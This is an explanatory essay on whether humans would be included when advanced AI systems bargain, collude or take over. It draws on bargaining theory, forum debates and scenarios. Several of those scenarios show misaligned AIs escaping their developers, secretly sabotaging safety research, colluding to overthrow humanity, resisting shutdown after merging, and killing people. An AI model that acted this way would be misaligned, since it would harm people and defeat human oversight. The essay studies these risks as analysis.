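# Would humans be part of a winning coalition among advanced AI systems, and how can the probability be estimated?

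## What it would mean for humans to be included

If several AI systems became much more capable than people, they could end up deciding among themselves who controls the world's resources. They might fight over those resources or strike a deal, which could give humans a share or nothing. Predicting how well humans would fare requires bargaining theory and political science as much as computer science. No AI systems this powerful exist yet, so researchers rely largely on models and invented scenarios.

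One such scenario is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a story by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three AI systems come close to war in December 2027. Agent-4 has escaped from an American company, and Deep-2 effectively runs China's leading AI developer. Both have their own goals and access to conventional and biological weapons. Elara-3 works for the American government and would probably win an all-out conflict. The three settle instead of fighting. Deep-2 takes half of space, Agent-4 takes a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 also gets Earth, because the other two care little for it.

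People in this story survive, grow rich and settle other planets, but they permanently lose three quarters of space. Only top US government officials know about the deal. China's rulers find out too late and lose power to a US-led world government. The story follows the branch where the deal holds largely because that branch was easier to model, so it isn't evidence that such a deal would hold. But it shows that we can't answer whether humans would be included without specifying which humans and what counts as being included.

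The three systems form a winning coalition, a group of agents that together can impose an outcome on everyone outside it. (*Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists nearly the same idea as a failure mode called "unilateral domination".) Humans are included if the coalition's outcome protects their interests, even if they aren't members. Most Americans in the story, for example, never hear of the negotiation that secures their quarter.

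Agent-4 and Deep-2 are misaligned, meaning their goals differ from those their developers intended. The word "goals" need not imply anything about an AI's inner life. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, and that these goals can differ from the intended ones.

An AI takeover is an outcome in which misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power, unless they were given it in a deal that they honor. The story above doesn't meet that definition. Neither does a coup by a few people with obedient AI systems, which Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines, although such a coup could exclude nearly everyone else from power just as thoroughly.

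### Dividing one unit

The standard account of how two parties divide something comes from John Nash's 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*. Suppose two parties can split one unit of a resource, and each values it linearly, so the last tenth is worth as much as the first. Each party's disagreement point is what it gets if talks fail, which here is nothing. Nash's solution is the split that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If one party takes x and the other takes 1 − x, the product is x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5, so each gets half.

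Nash showed that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions. It picks an outcome where no party could be made better off without making another worse off, treats identical parties identically, gives the same answer whatever units measure each party's satisfaction, and keeps that answer when an option it did not pick is removed.

Now suppose that by fighting, the first party could secure 0.999 of the unit and the other would get 0, with the remaining 0.001 destroyed. The product becomes (x − 0.999)(1 − x), which peaks halfway between 0.999 and 1, so the stronger party gets 0.9995 and the weaker one 0.0005. The rule still splits the gain from not fighting equally, but that gain is now only 0.001. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) analyzes situations of this kind, where threats matter.

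The weaker party's share therefore depends on what it can withhold from the other side, or the harm it can do, if bargaining fails. If it could destroy a tenth of the prize, the stronger party could secure only 0.9 by fighting, and Nash's formula would give the weaker party 0.05, a hundred times as much as before. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions. Experiments with human bargainers have not consistently supported Nash's formula or any of its rivals, and nobody knows which rule very capable AI systems would follow.

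The arithmetic also depends on both sides keeping their word. That requires a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it later would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 can at first rely on each other because neither could seize power alone. Their later deal with Elara-3 needs a stronger guarantee, so the three design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it, and have the world's chips replaced with chips that can run only Consensus-1. Many national leaders also welcome Consensus-1, but they cannot check what it will enforce, and it eventually betrays them.

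The other assumption to relax is that value is linear in resources. For most people, each further unit of resources is worth less than the one before. A weak party with such diminishing returns tends to settle for less, because it prefers a sure share to a gamble for a larger one. If one party's satisfaction in the even split above grew with the square root of its share, Nash's rule would give it a third instead of half. Elara-3 similarly accepts a quarter of space, though it would probably win a war, partly because the war would kill so many people and partly because it is risk-averse, like the people it represents.

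A weak party benefits when the strong party has diminishing returns to resources. An AI that already controls a galaxy, for example, might lose almost nothing it values by leaving one planet alone. This benefit disappears if the AI has insatiable goals, meaning that extra resources never lose their value to it relative to what humans need.

### Survival, a share, a say

Whether a share of 0.0005 is a disaster depends on what is being divided and how much people need. If the total is all the resources a spacefaring civilisation could reach, 0.0005 of it could be far more than humanity has ever had.

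Mohseni asks what share would leave humans exactly as well off as they were before AI. In his working formula, that share is one divided by the factor by which AI raises the productivity of resources in human hands. If AI makes them ten times as productive, a tenth is enough. For 0.0005 to be enough, the factor would have to be at least 2,000, and nothing in the bargain ensures that. Bargaining protects only a party's disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, and this can be less than it had before the other party existed. A deal can therefore be peaceful and voluntary and still leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed.

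There are three grades of inclusion to keep apart:

- Humans survive.
- Humans get a share that leaves them at least as well off as before AI.
- Humans have a say in decisions.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, contains a future that scores differently on survival, material welfare and human influence. In one of its two endings, a misaligned American system and its misaligned Chinese counterpart avoid a war by merging their aims into a single successor. By late 2029, poverty is over, most diseases have cures, and people live on a luxurious basic income. Human leaders keep their roles only for show, because the machines have captured the institutions and could overpower everyone. At that point, humanity has survived and is materially better off than before, but it has no say. In mid-2030, the successor needs the land and kills almost everyone with biological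 weapons.

Even survival is hard to define in this scenario. Robots scan the victims' brains and store copies for study or possible revival, so according to a footnote, arguably only a few people actually died. Anyone estimating the probability of survival has to state whether stored copies count and whether a remnant of a few thousand people would.

The second and third grades can be hard to tell apart. People who care only about consumption might be content in the world of late 2029. If they also value being able to correct the AI, as Mohseni considers in one extension of his model, comfort alone does not restore their old position. He compares humans in such a world to a domesticated species, which may live well but only on its keeper's terms.

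### Three routes in

A coalition might protect humans because it needs them. How much it needs them depends on its members' independence, the fraction of its output that an AI could still produce without human contribution. An AI that could produce 95% of its output alone, and that cared nothing for people, would lose by giving them more than 5% of its output in exchange for their help. In *AI 2027*, the new robot economy at first grows faster by trading with the human one, but by the end of 2029 some of the last people with anything to sell are collecting old equipment for scrap. Forethought describes a similar change in human politics, where rulers have always needed soldiers and officials but could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person.

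Humans might instead have the power to do damage. Late in 2027 in the same scenario, the leading AI could plausibly launch a coup but holds back because people could probably still shut it down. This kind of power gives humans time, but according to Mohseni, a fixed capacity for damage matters less as the AI's total output grows, because the damage becomes smaller relative to that output. An AI that tolerates people only because they are dangerous would also be better off without them.

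The remaining way for humans to be included is for some member of the coalition to care what happens to them. Elara-3 is the obvious example. *AI 2027* has another in its happier ending, where an American system, Safer-4, negotiates with a Chinese system that sees the Chinese population as an impediment and would betray it for very little in return. The two systems divide space roughly according to power, and Safer-4's side gets most of it. Americans do well because a strong member of the coalition cares about them in particular, while the Chinese government falls because its own AI does not care about it.

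There is disagreement about how much AI systems would need to care about humans to include them. If satisfying humans takes few resources, it might be enough for an AI to care just enough to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on them. But if an AI doesn't care about humans at all and they have no leverage over it, it has no reason to give them even a small amount, because any gift would be a loss to it.

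Law seems to be another route, and some economists hope it will work. Mohseni replies that law can keep binding the strongest party only if an enforcer can penalize violations, an AI that cares about humans enforces it, or the constraint is built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. That seems right for laws meant to outlast human power, though institutions could matter a great deal until then. Acausal trade is a stranger possibility, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by acting on predictions of each other's decisions. If it worked, it would be an unusual case of the coalition wanting something that humans can provide.

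An indifferent AI, one that wants nothing humans have, might leave them as they were. In the numerical example, the weaker party's disagreement point would then no longer be 0. Mohseni accepts this possibility but doubts that it fits an AI with insatiable goals, which could outbid people for land and energy without using force.

### What an estimate has to fix

A probability that humans will be included means little unless it specifies the degree of inclusion and the date. In *AI 2027*, for example, humans' status changes between late 2029 and mid-2030.

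The number of AI systems matters too. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, distinguish a unipolar outcome, in which one superintelligence shapes the future, from a multipolar one, in which several do. In their example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, so a single winner has a 10% chance of being friendly, whereas about 10% of a large population would be friendly. They tentatively judge the second situation safer, because even a mostly unfriendly population might leave humanity some influence "as part of a strategic coalition", as small states have in alliances. If the chances were independent, at least one of five systems would be friendly about 41% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 88%. Assuming independence is optimistic for systems trained by similar methods. A friendly system would also need enough power to influence the outcome, and a long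 war among AI systems could kill people whom none of them was targeting.

It is uncertain how many systems there will be. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first system ends up alone if it can prepare an attack in less time than its rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. With a lag of months and attacks and defences that take days, their illustrative weights put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. That figure assumes that the first system attacks as soon as it can, which rules out deals like the one Elara-3 made. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned systems would rather ally against people, which is a separate question. *The Many Kings Problem* (2026), a working paper by an independent researcher, argues that human survival depends mainly on the politics among AI agents.

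Finally, anyone giving an estimate has to specify whether it is conditional on AI takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 20%, and that humans have a 50% chance of surviving if it happens and a 95% chance if it does not. The overall chance of survival is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 86%. Two people who agree on all these numbers could report 50% and 86% because only one is assuming a takeover. If inclusion means having a say in decisions, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether it assumes a takeover, because misaligned systems would then hold effectively all power, which by definition leaves people with almost none.

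## Whether AI systems would ally with each other or with people

Having several powerful AI systems does little to help people if those systems would all rather deal with each other. The best-known argument that they would is point 34 of *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky describes a world with twenty superintelligences, all with different goals, plus humanity, and argues that the natural equilibrium is for the twenty to cooperate with each other and not with people. (In an equilibrium, no party would do better by changing its own behavior alone.) He says people couldn't take part in the AIs' agreements because, for example, they couldn't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

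The twenty could ally without liking each other or wanting similar things. Suppose two AIs each want the whole universe, and people can still switch both of them off. If being switched off is worth 0 to each AI and winning the universe is worth 1, then getting rid of the people and flipping a coin for the universe gives each an expected 0.5, which is better than being switched off. A pact like this is worthless only if the two have exactly opposite goals, so that every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Yudkowsky grants that one of two AIs with opposite goals might have a reason to betray the other, but he doubts that engineers control AI goals well enough to build such a pair.

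This arithmetic alone doesn't show that people lose. If people are strong enough to switch off both AIs, they are also strong enough to be useful allies, and one AI could help them against the other in return for half the universe, which would also be worth 0.5 to that AI. So the case that people would be excluded depends on AIs being able to make more reliable deals with each other than with people, and most of the arguments below are about that.

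The argument for an alliance against humans also depends on all twenty AIs being misaligned. In the comments on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, one reader argues that partly aligned AIs would form the more natural coalition. Misaligned AIs have unrelated goals, whereas AIs that each care somewhat about people share that concern and can organize around it. The misaligned AIs might band together in response, but only for convenience, like the Axis powers in the Second World War. The author conceded that this was a stronger argument than the one the post set out to refute, which assumes that none of the AIs cares about people.

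How reassuring this is depends on how many of the AI systems are friendly and how powerful those are. At Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's odds, about two of the twenty would be friendly, which would leave humans in a poor position unless those two were unusually powerful or the other eighteen couldn't agree.

### Inspecting code and merging

Two AIs might be able to read each other's code to check whether the other will keep a deal, whereas two people have to guess. Suppose an AI invents a weapon that could kill both people and rival AIs, but has bound itself never to use such a weapon against anyone who can confirm this promise from its code and has verifiably made the same promise. Some rival AIs may meet both conditions. People don't, because they can't read the AI's code well enough and have no code of their own to show. The arrangement would then keep the peace among those AIs without protecting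 people.

Today's AI systems would struggle to do this because training produces an enormous collection of numbers, and nobody can reliably read a system's goals from them. *A Common-Sense Case* avoids this problem by assuming that superintelligences would solve alignment for themselves, so each could write down its own values precisely. In its account, they wouldn't share the solution with us because every extra party to the deal would leave less for the others. People might try to force one of them to reveal the solution, but couldn't tell a real solution from a fake one.

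Even a superintelligence could be deceived when it inspects another AI's code. The other AI could show whatever code is most likely to win trust and then run something else. An AI that always showed its true code could be exploited by one that didn't. Each would need some guarantee that the code it read was the code that would later make the decisions. It is hard to say whether very capable systems would find this easy, because they would be better at both checking and deceiving.

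Two AIs that could merge into one would need to trust each other only briefly. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. They can also merge, which avoids some of these problems but adds others, because people inside a large company don't all work toward its owners' aims. Dai suggests that AIs would find merging much more attractive, since they could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals. *Consensus-1*, the enforcer in the AI Futures Project's story, is a similar idea.

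*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later forum post, describes the merger as a combination of utility functions, the formulas that score outcomes by how much an agent values them. The simplest combination is a weighted sum. If U₁ and U₂ are the two AIs' utility functions, their successor maximizes wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂, where w is between 0 and 1 and reflects their bargaining power. If the weights are equal and each AI's utility grows with the square root of its share of resources, the successor gives each side half. The formula has no separate term for human welfare, so people get nothing unless one of the original AIs cared about them or had a use for them.

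The formula works less well if both AIs value resources linearly. With equal weights, every division gets the same score, and with slightly unequal weights, the successor gives everything to one side. The AIs would have to write a division into the successor's goals or agree to a lottery. Merging can therefore enforce a bargain, but the AIs still have to reach one. Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for what counts as a fair bargain or where bargaining turns into extortion.

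In one proposed procedure, two AIs agree on a design for a shared successor, build it at a site they can both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut down. Neither has to prove it is trustworthy, as long as any cheating along the way would help the other side. The last step is difficult because an AI that has seen its partner shut down might decide to keep running.

Current AIs cannot merge in this way. If their ability to coordinate improves gradually, people might see partial mergers first and have time to react, although many AIs could still end up acting as one. Matching goals would not be enough to make them do so. Employees who all want their company to succeed still misunderstand each other and duplicate work. But AIs have an advantage over employees, because a developer can run a million copies of one model, all starting with nearly the same goals. These copies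 might count as a single party even before any merger.

Merging could also work against the common safety measure of making AIs corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change them. According to *Strategic implications*, a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't, since the merged system can't both accept a shutdown and resist it. If merging made AIs much more powerful, the ones still under human control would be at a disadvantage.

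### Trust from similar reasoning

*A Common-Sense Case* explains how AIs might cooperate through acausal trade, without reading each other's code. For any goal and situation, some decisions are better than others, so AIs that get better at making decisions should come to reason more alike. A superintelligence could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and it should expect them to cooperate if it cooperates and to betray it if it betrays them. People reason differently, so they and the AIs can't predict each other this way, and people would be left out even if no AI bore them any ill will.

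The argument holds only if the AIs are quite similar. Suppose two AIs each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other AI makes the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 3p on average and betraying is worth p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Copies of the same model might easily exceed this threshold. It is less clear that AIs from rival companies would, especially if they had different training and different jobs.

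Philosophers also disagree about whether this is a sound way to decide. On the standard causal view, the other AI's choice doesn't depend on yours, and betraying it leaves you better off whatever it does. Reasoning alike also won't settle the terms of a deal, because two AIs with the same methods but different goals will each prefer a different division of the universe. The post's author finds both this argument and the one about code plausible, but considers neither necessary.

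### Who negotiates most often

The post's main argument requires only that AIs negotiate with each other more often than with people. Suppose people offer an AI a reward for turning against a rival. The AI takes the offer seriously, but it talks to the rival many times before it next meets with the people. In those talks, it can mention their offer to win a concession on something else. The rival then suspects a betrayal, which makes one harder to carry out, and makes a better offer while the people aren't there to raise theirs. The post illustrates this with a story about a tribe caught between two colonial powers, though a reader replied that such powers often fought each other.

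AI systems may also have more to gain from each other than from people. According to a footnote, a small reward from people has to compete with what an AI could gain by negotiating over how to divide the galaxy. If an AI could get one more star system by covering for a rival, the human offer would hardly matter.

This seems the most believable argument for exclusion, because it needs no new technology or unusual decision theory. It is also the easiest to counter. Frequent negotiation gives AIs more chances to outbid people, but they still need a better offer. While people control the electricity, the computers and the courts, one AI may be unable to match what people can promise another AI. People could also talk to AIs far more often than the tribe's leader talked to the colonizers.

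Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora, raised a related objection in a Twitter debate with Yudkowsky, asking why a balance of power among AIs couldn't keep the law in force. Yudkowsky replied that there would be such a balance, "but not with us in it". D'Angelo pointed out that prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with the citizens they represent, yet the legal system mostly works.

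Yudkowsky answered that lawyers couldn't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo said they wouldn't want to even if they could, since it would make their own lives worse and go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed, but said building an AI with such values is the alignment problem. The example shows that a common language and frequent contact don't produce a conspiracy by themselves. But lawyers live among their clients, need their fees and answer to judges, and a coalition of superintelligences might face no equivalent constraints.

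Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, goes further and denies that collusion is the default. He claims that people can combine some sets of AIs in ways that prevent collusion. He says that showing other sets would collude doesn't refute this, because he never claimed that every arrangement would work. For instance, copies of a single model might collude where a more varied group would not. He thinks dismissing the whole approach should require something close to a theorem.

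Drexler also objects to treating every highly capable AI as a mind with ambitions. A system can be superhuman at designing a machine or finding faults in a plan without having any plans of its own. A comment on *A Common-Sense Case* gives the example of an AI that spends a moment evaluating the next five minutes of a hospital patient's treatment, then loses all memory of it and starts checking whether a building is stable. It doesn't know who sent the request or whether anyone is watching. It has little chance to build an alliance because it has no continuing relationships.

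Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asks what people could do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to plan and build defences before the stronger ones exist, and would keep physical resources out of reach of potential enemies. His position looks strongest for systems that answer limited questions. It is less reassuring about AI agents that remember their earlier work and pursue long projects. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build such agents.

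### The informer

All this concerns whether AIs could cooperate against people, but an exchange in July 2025 was about why they would want to. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in an essay that better defensive technology could prevent the ending of the scenario *AI 2027*. He based some of his hope on local security forces that no single AI controlled. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden replied that even AIs with completely separate histories might all turn out misaligned, and might then "collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils".

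Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, asked why AI systems would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. A single misaligned faction that sided with people could inform on all the others. People can also make offers openly, which conspirators can't.

The argument gets stronger as the number of conspirators grows. Suppose there are twenty, and each has a 95% chance of staying silent. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody informs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If they all reason alike and make the same choice, it stays at 95%. The commenter abramdemski noted in the same discussion that even hundreds of AI companies would be using similar methods and data. Having many companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their AI systems would decide independently whether to inform.

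Finnveden supported offering deals to AIs but didn't think it would reliably prevent a takeover by systems that were far smarter than people, widely deployed and eager to gain resources. He expected them to find some way of communicating with each other. Davidson agreed, but said this would at best let them communicate with each other as well as they already could with people. His reply is fair if a deal requires only a way to communicate, but it doesn't address the possibility that AIs could negotiate with each other much faster than people could take part.

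People also have to believe an informer. Finnveden thought that beyond some level of AI capability, people probably couldn't tell which faction was misaligned or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Davidson wondered whether debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, could help. Finnveden doubted it, mainly because an AI may know things that people can't check. He also mentioned that an argument can be too convoluted for a judge to find the mistake.

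Davidson thought an informer might have simpler evidence. It could show that another AI had tried to copy itself out of its developer's computers, or had known the right answer in an experiment and withheld it. He accepted that conspirators might prepare for this, but thought it would at least restrict their options. An informer is most useful while people can still check its story, which they might not be able to do once all the AIs are superintelligent.

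### Whose promises are worth more

Davidson argued that people have an advantage in making promises because they can use legal institutions that they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a takeover can't take each other to court, and they are asking each other for trust while breaking the law and lying to people. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after winning because they have undermined the rule of law. He was far from certain about this, since superintelligent AIs might, for example, invent a way of binding themselves to their promises that people didn't know about or refused to use.

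Finnveden expected the AIs to try to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than depend on promises. He said a coordinated takeover would seem meaningfully less likely to him if someone could show that this was very difficult. Davidson replied that people could do the same and use legal institutions as well. Finnveden doubted that a few individuals could manage it without a government, because they would find it hard to give AIs legal rights that were unlikely to be reversed, or weapons that would let AIs punish a broken promise. Arming AIs would also be dangerous in itself.

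Thane Ruthenis rejected such deals outright because he thinks people without enhanced intelligence can't enforce or verify an agreement with a superintelligence. He argues that the AI would betray people as soon as they stopped being useful, and that any tools it supplied for checking its compliance wouldn't work as promised. Davidson's point about the courts doesn't answer this objection, which is about whether people can trust the AI. Courts might help an AI trust people, but a deal made in advance needs trust on both sides.

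People don't have to rely as much on an AI's promises if it can deliver first. An AI that reveals a conspiracy has already provided something valuable, and people could reward it afterwards. They would have to trust an AI much more if it promised to fight a war for them and then share the universe. Ruthenis's objection is therefore stronger against an alliance with a superintelligence than against rewarding an informer that people could still control.

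### How much people would have to offer

In the same discussion, the commenter GideonF suggested that a misaligned AI might help people defeat two others in exchange for 80% of all reachable resources. Without people, it would have to share with both rivals. If it were sure of getting a third that way, the human offer would be better as long as the chance of people winning and then keeping the deal was above about 42%, since 0.42 × 0.8 is roughly a third. By the grades of inclusion used here, the remaining 20% could still leave people far better off than before AI, but they would have permanently given up most of the reachable resources.

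Finnveden agreed that the AIs might not all side with each other, but he thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer on this scale. He added that anyone counting on such an offer should say so clearly, because giving away most of the future is itself a serious loss. Davidson replied that a much smaller share would be enough for an AI with diminishing returns to resources. Finnveden accepted this and suggested that such an AI might be happy with a large bitcoin wallet. He was concerned about resource-hungry AIs. Nobody in the exchange could say which type developers are more likely to create.

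People might also fail to make an offer that would save them. Finnveden put the chance that humanity would credibly offer AIs large percentages of all future resources below 50%, even if doing so would prevent an AI takeover. He pointed out that people could do many things to reduce the risk of a takeover, and he doubted that they would do them. Davidson answered that a deal needs only a few people willing to give up resources, not the consent of all humanity.

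AIs could also bungle their negotiations. Finnveden considered this, but his first response was that developers would keep making AIs smarter until the AIs stopped making such mistakes. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals, while humans might not, but he still thought a credible offer from a few people was very realistic. Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how this path might succeed, and Finnveden said that this might make it seem more likely to him.

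Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much time people would have. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose to it. He would feel better if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month lag looked fine, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years. If he is right, people would have longer to find an AI willing to make a deal with them, and a slightly weaker AI would still be a useful partner.

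### Paying AIs that cooperate

Many of these difficulties are smaller if people make the deal earlier. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over but could help prevent a takeover by their successors. A schemer is an AI that hides its misalignment while pursuing its own goals. The proposal is for AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

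In an invented example, an AI called CoCo-Q automates software engineering at a leading company in March 2028. It is misaligned but knows it can't win, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research without anyone noticing. In December, the company deploys a more capable misaligned successor, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q gains nothing from the takeover unless CoCo-R happens to share its goals or decides to reward it. If people had offered CoCo-Q a deal, it might have revealed its misalignment, stopped the sabotage and told the company about security flaws.

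People have an advantage because they can negotiate with CoCo-Q before its successor, CoCo-R, exists. CoCo-Q could try to give CoCo-R the right goals, but it would have to work in secret, and its own developers failed at the same task. Relying on CoCo-R's gratitude would also leave CoCo-Q in a weak position.

The share of the future that people would have to promise the early AI depends on how much it trusts them. Suppose people have a 60% chance of keeping control without its help and an 80% chance with it. If they value resources linearly, they could promise it up to a quarter of the future and be no worse off, since 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of getting everything if it refuses and no chance if it accepts. If it fully trusts people to honor the promise once they have kept control, it should accept anything above 1.25%, because 0.8 × 0.0125 is 0.01. If it thinks they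 have only a one-in-ten chance of honoring it, it needs 12.5%. If it thinks the chance is below one in twenty, it needs more than a quarter, so no offer would suit both sides.

Agreement is much easier if the AI values each additional gain less than the last. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its share, the 12.5% it needed when it saw a one-in-ten chance of the deal being honored would fall to about 1.6%. Redwood Research thinks that many early scheming AIs could be satisfied with fairly little. Some might care about their own well-being or a cause such as animal welfare, and others might want resources but with diminishing returns.

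Redwood Research sees the main obstacle to deals between AIs and people as whether AIs can believe human promises. AIs aren't legal persons and can't sue a company that cheats them. Redwood proposes a foundation whose trustees represent the AIs' interests. A company would donate money for a particular AI, which would decide with the trustees how to use it, provided the use wasn't harmful. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. In the meantime, small, immediate payments for help that people can check right away would build a record of honesty.

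Negotiating is also riskier for the AI than for the company. By default, the AI forgets the conversation, while the company remembers whatever the AI admitted. Companies also sometimes teach AIs false facts in experiments, so an AI has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. An AI that isn't scheming might also claim to be, because its training data contained stories about such deals. Redwood Research would make payment depend on whether the AI was really scheming and able to help.

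Redwood Research is tentatively optimistic that people can overcome the credibility problem. Even if it is right, the deals would mainly make a takeover less likely. They would help people less after one, because misaligned AIs would then control the world in which the trustees, the escrow account and the courts operate. The deals therefore shouldn't much raise an estimate of the probability that the winning coalition includes people, if that estimate assumes a takeover.

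### Contracts, property and shared law

People could give AIs the legal means to make ordinary deals, instead of bargaining with one AI at a time. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue for this on grounds of human safety rather than AI welfare. In their game-theoretic model, people and misaligned AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

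They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would barely change this, and that AIs should instead have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which the law already gives to companies. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and each side would have something to lose from a war. Over a long period, the gains from trade could be far larger than anything either side could win by fighting.

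Trade can be worthwhile even if AIs are better than people at every job. Salib imagines an AI that wants to find prime numbers and has a limited number of chips. Any chip it uses to control a maintenance robot isn't finding primes, so it might have people maintain its servers in exchange for something they value and it can easily produce, such as a vaccine. Economists call this comparative advantage. The benefit of trading depends on how much each side gives up by doing a job, and a very capable AI may give up a lot.

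Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI would find 1,000 fewer primes if it did an hour of robot maintenance itself, and 10 fewer if it paid a person to do the same work. It gains 990 primes by hiring the person. But the person also uses land and energy. If the AI could use these to find 2,000 primes in that hour, it would do better to take them and do the maintenance itself.

Salib and Goldstein recognize this limit. Salib writes that people and the most capable AIs may eventually be unable to make any trade that benefits both, and then the model offers people no protection. He expects useful trade to last longer than most people assume, but how long depends on what the AIs are short of. If covering the Earth in solar panels is by far the cheapest way for them to get more computing power, "we may be doomed". If power stations in space cost almost as little, people might be fine. They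 could own a tiny share of a vast economy and still be rich by today's standards.

Critics of the proposal expect that point to come soon, because AIs can create new workers whenever they have the hardware. They also ask why AIs would keep respecting human property once they could safely take it. Property rights might then only give a misaligned AI time to gather resources. One suggested compromise is to give these rights to the first AIs but not to every copy, and to cap how much they can own. That might slow the process, but people would still need the power to enforce the cap.

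The economist Robin Hanson offers a reason why AIs might respect human property even when people have little left to sell. *Strategic implications* quotes his essay *Prefer Law To Values*, which compares life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees do little work, so they care more about whether the locals are law-abiding enough to respect their savings than about whether the locals share their values. If AIs kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, people could live comfortably even though they no longer ran the world.

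This depends on AIs needing such laws. If they can inspect each other's code or merge, they may have easier ways to keep the peace, and people would lose the protection of those laws. Even after living under human law for a long time, AIs could also agree on a new legal system that excludes people and bring it into force after taking power.

However, replacing a legal system is difficult when many parties rely on it, because no one gains by being the first to abandon it. An AI considering a plan to take everything from people would also have to consider that its partners would be as clever as it was and would have shown they were willing to rob anyone too weak to resist. An AI that expected to fall behind the others might prefer laws that protect the weak, while one confident of staying ahead would have less reason to want them.

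## What coalition theory says about weak members

AI systems that trusted each other completely would still have to decide how many members their coalition needed. Political scientists, sociologists and economists have studied the same decision among people, mostly in parliaments and juntas. Some of their theories predict that a weak party is the most attractive partner, while others predict that a coalition will drop it first.

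### Cheap partners

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that people form coalitions just large enough to be confident of winning. This size principle applies when the winners gain only what the losers lose and can divide it however they like. Every unnecessary member then takes a share that the others could have kept. A weak party that asks for little can therefore be a better partner than a strong one, as long as it adds enough strength for the coalition to win.

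Suppose humans have 3 units of power and two AIs have 4 and 5, and any group with more than half of the total of 12 can defeat the rest. Any two of the three can then win. The sociologist William Gamson's 1961 theory predicts which two will ally, and *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) puts it into mathematical form. Gamson's main hypothesis is that everyone expects partners to demand a share of the winnings in proportion to what they contribute. The AI with 4 units would then get 57% of the winnings (4/7) by allying with humans and 44% (4/9) by allying with the other AI. Humans would get 43% with the weaker AI and about 38% with the stronger one. Humans and the weaker AI prefer each other, so they form the winning coalition with the least total power.

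Another sociologist, Theodore Caplow, had reached a similar result in 1956 by assuming that each member of a group of three wants to control as many of the others as possible. A member controls any weaker ally, and both allies control the outsider. The AI with 4 would control both of the others if it allied with humans, but only the humans if it allied with the AI with 5, so it has no reason to join the stronger AI. Caplow predicted that the weakest member would be in the winning pair whichever partner it chose.

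He eventually analyzed eight patterns of strength among three members. When two members are equally strong and the third is weaker, both strong members seek an alliance with the weak one, because neither could dominate the other. When one member is stronger than the other two combined, no alliance forms, since the strongest doesn't need one and the other two can't beat it. Laboratory tests with people broadly supported these predictions, although the experimenters made every alliance permanent.

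### Power without weight

Accepting a small share of the gains does not help a party that adds nothing to a coalition. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index that measures what a member adds by how often it turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The index covers every possible order in which members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the decisive member is the one whose arrival first gives the coalition a majority. A member's index is the fraction of orders in which it is decisive. The National Academies' biographical memoir *William Harrison Riker* describes Riker studying Shapley and Shubik's paper early in his career.

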